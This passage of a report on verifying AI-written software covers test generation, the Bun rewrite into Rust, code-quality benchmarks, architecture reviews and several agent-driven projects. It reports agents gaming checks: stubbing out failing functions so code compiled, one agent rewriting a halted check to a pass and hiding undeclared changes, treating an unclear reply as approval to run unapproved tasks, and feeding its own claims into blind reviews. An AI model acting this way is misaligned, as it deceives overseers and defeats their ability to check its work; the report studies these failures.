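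The tool took an average of 259 seconds per request on 13 real requests. Of the 60 scenarios it generated, 56 had the correct form. It produced 89 test scripts, discarded 41 after comparing them with the scenarios, and ran the other 48 successfully. All nine practitioners surveyed agreed that the scenarios captured the acceptance criteria, and several estimated that the tool could save up to a day of work.

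The study didn't measure whether the tests it produced found faults. "Correct form" meant that a scenario had the required keywords. People reviewed the scenarios, but nobody ran them directly. The scripts mostly go to the changed screen and back, so a pass may show little more than that a user can reach it. BMW's team also often replaces the app's servers with prepared data in such tests, which leaves the connection between app and server untested.

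A summary of the code helps the tool describe screens that exist, but it can also carry a fault from the code into the expected result. The practitioners' review against the original request protects against this. For the clinic, it would be safer for the agent to draft scenarios from the request alone, and for a person to approve them before the agent reads the code to turn them into working tests.

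Ferreira (2025), in *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, used two steps of this kind for web applications. The first produced scenarios from short descriptions of what a user wants, and the second used the code of the web pages to turn the scenarios into scripts. Users found the scenarios helpful 95% of the time, and some scenarios revealed cases that people had overlooked. Of the test cases, 60% were usable immediately, 8% needed minor fixes, 24% needed another attempt with more information, and 8% had to be discarded. AI drafting therefore seems to make tests less work to write, and it may help most by suggesting cases for a person to consider.

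### The Bun rewrite

A large existing test suite can let agents work much faster than people could review their work. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

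Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and test what Bun does when it runs other programs, so they worked on the new version without translation. Because they existed before the agents started, a misunderstanding during the port couldn't affect the expected results. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks.

Sumner first had the agents write a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files. None of the code worked at first, and a reorganisation revealed about 16,000 errors that prevented it from compiling into a runnable program. When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. Compiling was a poor test of whether the code worked, since an empty function can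 compile too. Sumner changed the instructions and told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

The test suite was a much stricter check. In its first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Nobody had skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were really running. He merged the new version once the whole suite passed on all six platforms. At least two AI reviewers also examined each change and caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

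Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the release build, the version users get. The developers' own build worked, so only a test of the release build would have shown the fault. In another, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects exceeded the new limit. Tests should therefore cover the release build and use data as large as users have.

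Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the account comes from the engineer who ran the project. The engineer used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Few teams have such a thorough test suite, and Bun's took years to build. The project was also unusually easy to check because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did, whereas a team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with.

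Teams replacing existing software can still use the method by recording what the old program does in many situations before an agent changes it, but the recordings will include the old program's faults. If the clinic had recorded its original reminder service in July, the tests would have required every new version to announce a 10:00 appointment as 11:00. A person should therefore check a sample of the recordings against the specification.

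### What passing tests can miss

Tests check only what somebody thought to specify. If nobody considered what should happen when a doctor calls in sick, the waiting list might keep offering that doctor's cancelled slots to patients, and every test would still pass. Zietsman also notes that a specification can be wrong, in which case the tests confirm the wrong behaviour. Finding these problems takes people who use the system and a way for them to report what went wrong. Some faults depend on conditions in the live system, such as a partly failed network, so the clinic would still need to monitor the system after launch.

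Tests are also a poor guide to whether code respects a project's design. Yu and colleagues scored agents' solutions on tests and on design constraints the researchers had collected from old reviews. On their set of smaller tasks, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but 36% to 43% of their solutions broke at least one constraint that applied. Passing the tests had almost no association with respecting the constraints. The highest figure for any agent was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

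Some of the broken constraints concerned behaviour that better tests could have covered. In one Django task, the code should have caught one particular error when locking a file, but the agent's version caught a much wider class of errors and could have hidden real problems. When agents revised their work to fit the constraints, the test pass rates of all but one model fell, so revised code needs testing again. AI models judged the constraints and agreed with human experts on 81% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain.

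Maintainers' decisions give a more direct measure. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written ones. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally do.

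Newer models haven't closed the gap. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, gives each solution a "basic" score for passing behavioural tests and a "tasteful" score that also requires good code, which includes following the project's practices and avoiding bloat. Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of tasks by the basic measure and 34.7% by the tasteful one. On a later *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% and 39.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 60% and 36.8%. AI models judge the code's quality here too, but the agents tested are much more capable than those in the other two studies.

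More behavioural tests wouldn't fully close this gap. If an agent copies the clinic's time conversion into five files, each copy can produce the right reminder today, and every test will pass. The duplication causes trouble later, when the clinic opens its branch in Spain and somebody updates only four of the copies.

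## Reviewing the whole design at intervals

A reviewer of a single change only has to decide whether that change is acceptable. The clinic's five copies of the time conversion could each pass review because each arrived in a different pull request. Someone who reviews the whole design sees the copies together and asks questions that rarely come up about a single change. Do the parts still connect as the team intended? Does the same logic now appear in several places? Which old decisions no longer make sense? How much of the system would the next few requests affect?

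### Choosing when to review

A team can hold a review after a set time, after a set number of merged changes, or when some measurement passes a limit. A fixed schedule is easiest to remember, but the pace of work with agents varies widely, as the 11-day rewrite of Bun showed. A count of merged changes tracks the amount of work more closely. Nobody seems to have measured the best interval. The clinic could reasonably start with one review before launch, then hold another after every fifty merged changes or three months, whichever comes first.

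A measurement can prompt a review before the next scheduled one. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) recommends tracking the number of structural faults as well as the number per thousand lines of code. The rate falls whenever the program grows faster than the number of faults, so it can improve even if nobody fixes any.

The architects' focus group in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* agreed that the amount of human oversight should depend on criticality, which one participant defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. By that standard, the clinic's calendar needs closer review than the layout of its booking page, because fixing a mistake in the calendar may mean moving real appointments.

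### Comparing the intended structure with the code

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described a way to compare a team's picture of a system with the code. It needs three things:

1. A drawing of the intended structure, with a box for each part and an arrow wherever one part should use another.
2. A list of the actual connections, such as which function calls which, that a tool extracts from the code.
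3. A map that assigns files or functions to the boxes.

A program uses the map to turn the extracted connections into arrows between boxes, then compares the two sets of arrows. If H is the set of arrows in the drawing and S is the set from the code, the result has three groups:

- **Convergences** (H ∩ S) are arrows in both.
- **Divergences** (S \ H) are arrows in the code that nobody drew.
- **Absences** (H \ S) are arrows in the drawing that the code lacks.

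The three groups together make up the reflexion model. In one trial, an engineer who knew Unix memory systems used the method to learn an unfamiliar one in NetBSD, a 250,000-line operating system. The map took seven lines, because one line could cover every file with "pager" in its name. The tool compared the drawing with more than 15,000 extracted calls in twenty seconds. It showed that the file system called the pager, which moves data between memory and disk, although the engineer hadn't drawn that arrow. The engineer looked at those calls and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, which anyone planning to change either part would need to know.

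That session took an hour, not counting the extraction. A Microsoft engineer preparing to reorganise Excel computed reflexion models several times a day for four weeks, using a map of almost 1,000 entries. Most reviews need far less work. Murphy explains in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* that an engineer can start with a rough map, cover only the relevant part of the system, and stop refining once the model is good enough for the task.

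The developer should draw the intended structure from the specification and decision records before looking at the code. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues watched five software professionals use a tool that compares such a drawing with the code on their companies' own systems. Three of them came to prefer dragging pieces of code onto the drawing and seeing which arrows appeared. This is quicker and a good way to explore unfamiliar code, but a drawing copied from the code will agree with it.

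A coding agent can write the map and set up the extraction, but an ordinary program should produce the list of connections, because a model that reads only some of the files can miss the one that matters, as with the models that checked decision records.

### Finding the clinic's second writer

Suppose the clinic's developer had held a review before launch, when every change had passed and nobody knew of any faults. The developer draws four boxes, for the booking page, the waiting list, the calendar and the reminder service. Since the booking page already fills slots, the waiting list should ask it for a slot. The comparison might then come out like this:

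| Connection | In the drawing | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking page writes to the calendar | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Waiting list asks the booking page for a slot | Yes | No | Absence |
| Waiting list writes to the calendar | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Booking page tells the reminder service about cancellations | Yes | No | Absence |
| Reminder service reads the calendar | Yes | Yes | Convergence |

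Two modules write slots. The developer had seen both pieces of code, but weeks apart, and each was reasonable for its own feature. Seeing the two arrows side by side naturally leads the developer to ask what happens when both modules write at once, and so to find the double booking before it affects any patient. The table also shows that the reminder service is never notified of cancellations.

The extraction has to distinguish reading from writing, because a plain list of imports would show only that several parts use the calendar, which is also true of the intended design. If the waiting list sends its commands straight to the database, the developer may also need the database's log to see which parts write what. Three of the five professionals in Buckley and colleagues' study also wanted information from outside the source code, such as events arriving from another company's software.

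The comparison would miss the reminder fault. The reminder service reads the calendar, as the developer intended, so the table shows a convergence. The fault is in how each side interprets the time it reads or writes, and the method of Murphy and colleagues compares arrows but not their meaning. A reviewer should therefore follow each important arrow, including those marked as convergences, and ask how the code at each end interprets the data. For the clinic, asking "Is this 10:00 in local time or UTC?" would be enough to find the fault.

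### Trying out likely changes

A codebase can match its design diagram and still be a poor basis for later changes. To check for this, the reviewer lists a few changes the team expects within a year or so and works out which files each would affect. For the clinic, opening the branch in Spain would require editing all five copies of the time conversion code, which is a reason to merge them first.

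One problem in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, shows how much an early design choice can matter. The agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then is asked to support JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. Each new request requires a large rewrite if the agent has scattered details of Python throughout the program, but only a modest addition per language if it has put all language-specific code behind a common interface.

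Some expected changes never happen, and preparing for them complicates the program needlessly. Repairing the design makes sense when the change is likely, or when the repair would also simplify the current code. Both are true of the five conversions.

Reviewers can also try a repair on the drawing before touching the code. Three of the professionals Buckley and colleagues watched did this, six times in all. One moved an interface to a different part and saw a violation disappear. Another moved a class that seemed to be in the wrong place and found that this would create a circular dependency, in which two parts each need the other. That explained why the class was there, so the participant left it alone. A team could also have an agent make a likely change in a scratch copy, then look at which files it had to edit.

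### Fixing the code or changing the decision

There are three possible responses to a departure. If someone assigned a file to the wrong box in the map, the reviewer corrects the map. If the code is wrong, the team changes the code. If the code turns out to be right, the team changes the intended design and writes a new decision record.

The clinic's second writer calls for a change to the code, which would take the form of ADR 5 and the database constraint from the earlier sections. But a dependency can be right even if the drawing omits it. In one of Buckley and colleagues' cases, an architect found code that bypassed the system's official interfaces. The development team explained that using those interfaces would ruin the system's performance, and the architect agreed to change the drawing.

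However, people often leave violations in place after finding them. The five systems ranged from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code and belonged to four financial companies. Four to seven months after the sessions, none of the participants had removed more than half of the violations they had found, two had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest. Only one had changed any code. The participants said they lacked the people, new features took priority, and the violations had become embedded in the system.

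Buckley and colleagues also describe a case at IBM in which reviews every four or five months for two years led to no violations being removed. Another company made such reviews standard and set up a formal process for removing violations, and the number of violations fell over the product's life. That company was building a family of related products, so it probably had more reason than most to keep the structure consistent.

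These studies predate coding agents, which can do much of the tedious repair work. But someone still has to ask for the repairs, and most of the broken rules in Ghimire and Damian's recent study stayed broken.

Choosing fewer repairs and finishing them probably helps. *Towards Automated Identification of Violation Symptoms of Architecture Erosion* (2023) cites research by Brunet and colleagues on four open-source systems, in which a few parts of each system caused most of the violations. Some violations came back after developers removed them. A team could therefore pick the worst two or three sources, name a person to finish each repair, and add an automatic check afterward. The remaining violations can go on the list of known exceptions described in the section on invariants.

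### What happens when agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* gives the most detailed evidence on how a program changes when nobody reviews its design. It has 36 problems split into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the program it has built so far and a request for new behaviour, but it never sees the tests or its earlier conversations. The requests describe only what a user or another program would see from outside, so the agent chooses the program's structure and has to work with that choice at later checkpoints.

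None of the 15 models tested got through every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the new tests at 55 of the 196 checkpoints (28.1%). When all the tests from earlier checkpoints also had to pass, the figure dropped to 29 (14.8%).

Part of the gap is inherited error, as in Sagenschneider's experiment, so the agent didn't necessarily break an old feature at each of the other 26 checkpoints. Suppose an agent misses one unusual case at the first of five checkpoints, never repairs it, and gets everything else right. It passes the new tests at four of the five checkpoints, but it passes at none of the five when the earlier tests are included. The published totals don't separate mistakes of this kind from features that worked and then broke.

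The tests are also demanding. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover the behaviour the request explicitly describes, at 66.8% of checkpoints, so many of the failures involved error handling and cases the agent had to work out for itself.

Newer models have improved these results only slightly. On the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with earlier tests included, passing 16.3% of checkpoints, three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. On the new tests alone, it passed 31.6% of checkpoints, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.1%. The leaderboard didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra.

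The code also got harder to work with. In 77% of the runs in the original experiment, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. The measure used was cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function chooses between paths. The average number of functions that scored at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It repeated almost the same code for each of seven command-line options, and the agent never moved that code into a shared function. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

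Programs written by people also deteriorate, but less often. The researchers applied the same measure to 473 Python projects on GitHub, and it rose in 53% of them. The measure rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps aren't really comparable, because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature and a commit to an established project may fix one line.

Asking for better code helped mostly at the beginning. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan first. With the list, the average share of complexity in complex functions was 34% to 58% lower, depending on the model. But with either prompt, the code still deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem when it had the list.

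The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average and slightly reduced the share of checkpoints that passed every test. A team could reasonably use prompts like these but would still need to review the whole program later. The experiment didn't include periodic reviews, so it can't show how much they would have helped.

### Working out structural erosion

The measure that rose in 77% of runs is structural erosion. To calculate it, the researchers give each function a "mass":

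mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. It ranges from 0, when no function is that complex, to 1, when every function is.

Take a program with three functions, of which the third later grows:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| B | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
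| C, at first | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| C, after growing | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only C is above the limit. At first, erosion is 72 ÷ (40 + 24 + 72), or 0.53. After an agent adds several features to C, erosion rises to 200 ÷ (40 + 24 + 200), or 0.76.

Erosion can fall even when the design gets worse. Suppose the agent now pastes a small function, with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines, into five files. Each copy has a mass of 9, so the total mass rises from 264 to 309 and erosion falls from 0.76 to 0.65. *SlopCodeBench* has a separate measure, verbosity, that includes duplicated code. An agent could also cut C into three pieces that all score below 10, which would bring erosion to zero even if nobody could understand one piece without reading the other two.

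The formula also doesn't account for which parts of the program use which others. The clinic's two writers could both be short, simple functions that contribute nothing to erosion.

Sagenschneider also points out that the measure doesn't account for where the complexity is. Some of the sixty rules in that experiment involved checksums and phone number formats, which need a lot of branching in any design. The two versions of the program had almost the same total mass. But in the Spring version, when the agent got no extra guidance, 62% of the mass above the limit was in the one class that every new rule had to change. In the other version, none of it was in the equivalent place. A complicated checksum that nobody edits is much less of a worry than a complicated function that every request passes through, so a reviewer should look at how often people change each complex function.

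Erosion is also a poor predictor of failure. In *SlopCodeBench*, its correlation was −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50. A sudden rise in erosion is a reason to inspect the code, but a team shouldn't treat the erosion score as a target.

Sagenschneider's experiment included something close to a clean-up triggered by a metric. In one arrangement, a tool graded the structure of each change, and a poor grade led to one extra round of reorganisation, which happened after 195 of 1,200 changes. Average erosion fell by about half in both versions of the program, although it varied a lot between runs. The share of late changes after which every rule still worked rose slightly in the Spring version, from 26.7% to 30.8%, but fell from 32.5% to 16.7% in the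 other version. An agent can break code while reorganising it, so the team should run the full set of tests after a clean-up.

### Established projects

Larsen and Moghaddam's results are more reassuring. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of adoption, from six months before adoption to six months after. They used a tool to count four kinds of architectural smell: circular dependencies, packages that depend on less stable ones, parts that connect to too many others, and oversized packages.

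Adoption increased the amount of code by an estimated 12.8%. The estimated increase in the number of smells was 1.1%, but the data are consistent with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. Smells per thousand lines fell, but only because the projects had more lines.

Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that adopting agents does not by itself justify stricter architectural safeguards in the short term. That seems fair for the projects they studied, which already had a structure before they adopted agents and presumably had maintainers who cared about it. The agents in *SlopCodeBench*, by contrast, started with an empty folder and no supervision.

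The two studies also measure different things. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts, though they didn't test this.

Six months may be too short for damage to show, and the researchers recommend looking again after at least a year. Their tool also had no record of what each team intended. It would not flag the clinic's second writer, because two parts that both use a calendar don't form a circle or any of the other patterns it checks for. A system that agents are building from scratch probably needs its first review early, before other code depends on its mistakes. An established system with a stable structure can wait longer, as long as somebody occasionally compares it with the intended design.

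### People and AI models as reviewers

Nobody seems to have directly compared people and AI models as reviewers of a whole design. The nearest evidence comes from Sagenschneider's experiment, where the AI reviewer didn't stop old rules from breaking.

The AI reviewer did change the structure. In the version built on Sagenschneider's own framework, the share of complexity in the largest file rose from 8.6% to 13.5% because the reviewer kept proposing to merge related functions. The other four arrangements had little effect on that version's layout. The reviewer saw one change at a time, so its small, sensible suggestions gradually altered the design without anyone deciding to change it. A team that uses an AI reviewer on every pull request has an extra reason to look at the whole system now and then.

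It is hard to say whether the merging was an improvement. Across the experiment, the more concentrated Spring version cost about 15 cents less per change, and the agent finished each change 48 seconds sooner, although developers often assume that spreading logic across many small functions makes a program easier to change. A fresh agent also recalled slightly more of the program's rules after reading the finished Spring code. These results are more credible because they count against the author's own framework, but they come from only one program in each style. Size alone isn't a good reason for a reviewer, human or AI, to break up a file.

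The focus group considered what people should keep doing themselves. Its 22 participants, who met for 90 minutes at a conference in July 2026, broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, answer for them, and write the rules that agents must follow. AI could suggest and compare options. One participant's team had a document of basic rules that "only humans can touch".

The participants also worried about "cognitive debt", which builds up when people accept work without thinking it through and slowly stop understanding their own system. The report on the group adds that when an agent asks for approval too often, people start agreeing automatically, much as they dismiss cookie banners. Occasionally reviewing the whole design gives developers a chance to rebuild their understanding of the system. Drawing the intended structure also tests that understanding, since a developer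 who can't do it without asking the agent has lost track of the system.

This is the opinion of a particular group. Most of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire were academics, only three used AI for nearly all their professional work, and software architects have an obvious interest in concluding that architects are still necessary. But there is also a practical argument for that conclusion, which is that whether to accept a departure often depends on facts that aren't in the code, such as whether the clinic plans to open in Spain.

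It is reasonable to have the agent search for problems and a person judge what it finds. The agent can map the files, look for duplicated logic and trace what a likely change would touch. It should have the specification and the decision records to check against. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) notes that OpenAI, in the project the next section describes, already has agents search periodically for broken structural rules. A person should draw the intended structure, read the list of departures from it and decide what to do about each one.

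The person doesn't have to read every line. One participant in the focus group was content not to know how a part works inside, as long as it is well contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside. At the clinic, the developer could leave the reminder service's internals to the agent and its tests, and spend the time checking which parts write to the calendar and how each one interprets "10:00".

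## Results from projects that combined these practices

Four published accounts describe projects that used several of these practices together. In three of them, people read little or none of the agents' code before accepting it, so they relied on specifications, rules, tests and automated audits to catch faults. All four accounts come from the people who did the work, and none has a comparison group, so they can't establish how much the practices helped. They do describe where the practices failed and how people responded.

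### A product with no handwritten code

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers began building an internal product in an empty repository, with a rule that they would write none of the code themselves. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. The team grew to seven engineers and merged about 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of colleagues used the product. Lopopolo, who worked on the project, estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

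In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half of the work he was ten times slower than he would have been by hand. Whenever Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked which tool, document or rule it lacked and had Codex add it.

The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task, soon went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Plans for complex work include a log of progress and decisions. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to each other properly, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

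The team also set strict structural rules. Each business area has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code can depend on other layers in only one direction. Shared services such as login must enter through a single interface. Custom lints and structural tests enforce these rules, and the lints' error messages include instructions for the agent on fixing the violation. Within these rules, Codex is largely free to choose how to write the code. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

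To test a change, Codex can start its own copy of the application, operate the user interface, and read the logs and speed measurements. An engineer can therefore ask for a start-up time under 800 milliseconds, for example, and expect Codex to measure it. Codex can also record one video of a bug and another of the application working after the repair.

People may review a pull request but don't have to. Other agents review it, and the author agent responds to their comments until they have no more objections. At first, this process sometimes didn't converge because the author agent accepted every comment. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and leave out minor points, and let the author agent postpone or reject comments. By the time of the interview, people did most of their reviewing after the merge, on a sample of the code. A person still had to approve a short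 test of the whole application before each release.

The biggest problem was untidy code. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up, which wasn't enough to keep up with the agents. The engineers therefore wrote their recurring complaints down as rules, such as using the shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now look for code that breaks these rules and open small pull requests to fix it, most of which take a person less than a minute to review. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the agents also take account of which earlier proposals people accepted or rejected. This automates part of the periodic design review, although the agents may miss bad patterns that nobody has described yet.

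The engineers also understood their own system less well. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he often lost track of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. The seven engineers needed a daily 45-minute meeting to tell each other what had changed.

Böckeler objects that OpenAI's account describes measures that protect the code's internal quality but none that verify what the product does. This is a little harsh, since the agents operated the application and a person tested each release. But neither Lopopolo's post nor the interview gives the number of faults that reached users, so readers can't tell how well the testing worked. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without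 a similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

One of the published speed figures is probably wrong. Tessl reports that the team went from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70 as the models improved, a twentyfold rise. OpenAI's post gives 3.5 per day, which fits the other numbers much better, because merging 1,500 pull requests in five months at 3.5 per engineer per week would have taken about 20 engineers. If the figure of 70 per week is right, the rise was about fourfold.

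### More checking code than product code

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach by one person. One of the researchers, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes slides, documents and PDFs accessible to people with disabilities. American public universities faced a legal deadline for this in April 2026, later extended by a year. Claude wrote the code, and the professor inspected almost none of it, to find out whether other controls could maintain its quality.

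The project had 18,662 commits, or about 220 a day, so nobody could have read them all. Even rare mistakes add up over that many commits, so if an agent ignored a written rule in one commit out of a thousand, the project would have about 19 violations by the end.

After each failure, the professor asked whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If a rule was missing, the professor either changed the design to make the mistake impossible or added a check to catch it. By the end, the product had about 420,000 lines, and the material for controlling and checking the agents had 1.16 million, or 2.75 times as many.

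| Supporting material | Lines |
|---|---|
| Tests and other checks that run the program | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
| Checks that read the code without running it | 238,000 |
| Development tools | 162,000 |
| Software for managing the agents | 110,000 |

These totals include 577 code checks written specifically for the project and more than 300 property-based tests. Agents can produce lines of code with very little human work, so the ratio exaggerates the human effort. It still suggests that a team planning to stop reading code should expect the checks to become a large piece of software that also needs maintenance.

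The project first used agents to check other agents' work. The professor wrote instructions setting out the structural rules, such as which parts could use which others, and a group of agents audited the code against them. This stopped working as the program grew. An agent could no longer take in the whole repository, so each audit covered one area. The audits were expensive, their results varied from run to run, and the structure kept drifting. The professor then made a catalogue that lists each part of the system with its files, its boundaries and the checks that apply to it. Ordinary programs using the catalogue replaced the auditing agents one area at a time.

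The catalogue also helped with a problem raised in the section on design decisions, that an agent looks up a rule only if it suspects one exists. Before a task starts, software finds the rules for the files the agent will change and adds only those to the agent's instructions. In the clinic's system, any agent about to edit the calendar would learn that only the booking service writes to slots, even if there was nothing about slots in its task.

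Some users reported documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning, so the professor built a stricter checker based on the accessibility standard itself. The professor also applied the same lessons to two smaller projects. Both started faster, but new kinds of failure kept appearing in them.

Davis and colleagues present this as a theory to test, and they didn't measure how many faults remained in the product. The professor had sixteen years of experience and full authority to change the design, the tools and the rules. A developer in a large company who saw the same failure might be able to fix only one instance of it.

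### Removing an invariant with repeated audits

A third project relied much more on AI reviewers. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports a change to a 717,725-line program that Abenhaïm, its only developer, had written with AI. The program is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. It had been built around the invariant that the panel showing an AI request stays open until the request finishes. If a memory fault turned the panel grey, the user could either wait without seeing anything or close the panel and lose the work. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue after the panel was closed, and the panel to pick up the live output when reopened, with nothing lost or repeated.

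Many parts of the program relied on the old invariant, and no existing test described the new behaviour. The Bun rewrite had an old version to compare with, but here the specification had to serve as the standard. The work went through five phases, each in a new session:

1. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, studied the code and discussed the scope with Abenhaïm.
2. It wrote a specification, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
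3. It audited the specification against the existing code 14 times and made about 85 corrections. The number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160 as the audits uncovered further dependencies.
4. It wrote the new code in 2 hours and 22 minutes. At first it refused to start, because a half-finished change would have broken the program, so Abenhaïm agreed to three large steps. Another session fixed the compilation and test errors.
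5. It audited the new code against the specification 17 times and made 116 corrections.

Nobody ran the program until all this was finished, and nobody reviewed the code. The final change touched 189 files. It worked the first time Abenhaïm tried it, the older unit tests still passed, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in AI use, not counting Abenhaïm's time. That is about $12 for each of the 201 corrections, but the total includes writing the specification and the code, so the audits alone cost less per correction.

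Thirty sessions without a bug is encouraging, but it mainly rules out common faults. A race condition that appears in 1% of sessions has about a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the thirty.

The number of corrections is also hard to interpret, because it includes ambiguities and small deviations as well as defects. Abenhaïm also had to estimate it for five of the 14 specification audits, because the records were lost. The auditor was the same model that wrote the specification and the code. Abenhaïm argues that this is acceptable because each audit started afresh and compared the code with a document that no longer changed. A fixed specification gives the auditor something definite to check against, but this check can't reveal a misunderstanding in the specification itself, which Abenhaïm had only skimmed.

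Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and nobody tried the same change with another method. But the company has published the final specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs. Anyone can also download the program before and after the change and try closing the panel.

### An agent that judged its own checks

Abdo and Brom kept people more involved. In their workflow for Claude Code, the user must approve the specification, the plan and the task list before the next stage begins. A reviewing agent compares each document with a fixed list of defects. Another agent carries out the tasks and may change only the files each task names. After every block of tasks, the main agent compares the files in the project folder with a list it made at the start, and it should stop the work if it finds a change that no task declared.

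Nearly all these controls are written instructions, the kind of enforcement Hartman calls persuasion. The main agent runs the check, decides what the result means and writes the record.

The researchers used the workflow on nine features in seven projects. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software, and one of those was their own paper about the workflow. The checks needed no changes because they compare files regardless of their content. When the study ended, five of the nine features were finished and 288 of the 581 planned tasks were complete.

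The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from software that synchronised the folder with cloud storage. In three more, the main agent had changed files outside any task, mostly because the researchers asked it to. Another came from a command that checked finished work. Only one came from the agent carrying out the tasks, which had run an extra syntax check that left files behind.

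The check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases, and three of those stops were over harmless changes by the synchronising software. In several other cases, the main agent wrote down a reason and carried on. In one, it recorded that the work had stopped, then seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the agent still began checking the next block four minutes later.

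The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. Abdo and Brom found more in checks that the main agent had recorded as clean. At least three times, the main agent also made a new starting list that already included changes from outside the tasks, so later comparisons couldn't reveal them.

Human approval also failed in one case. The main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter and got an unclear answer about changes "related to the author, etc." It took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The main agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the researchers, who later had the replacement reversed.

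The reviewing agent was more useful. In 15 of 20 first reviews, including those of every specification and task list, it reported at least one blocking problem, one serious enough to fix before the work continued. Common problems were technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and tests that nobody could run as written. These take little work to fix in a document, but much more if they are discovered in finished work. However, nobody confirmed that all the findings were real defects, and nobody knows what the reviewer missed.

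The reviewer was also supposed to work without seeing the main agent's own account of its work. But in 39 of the 81 recorded review requests, the main agent added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed the earlier problems.

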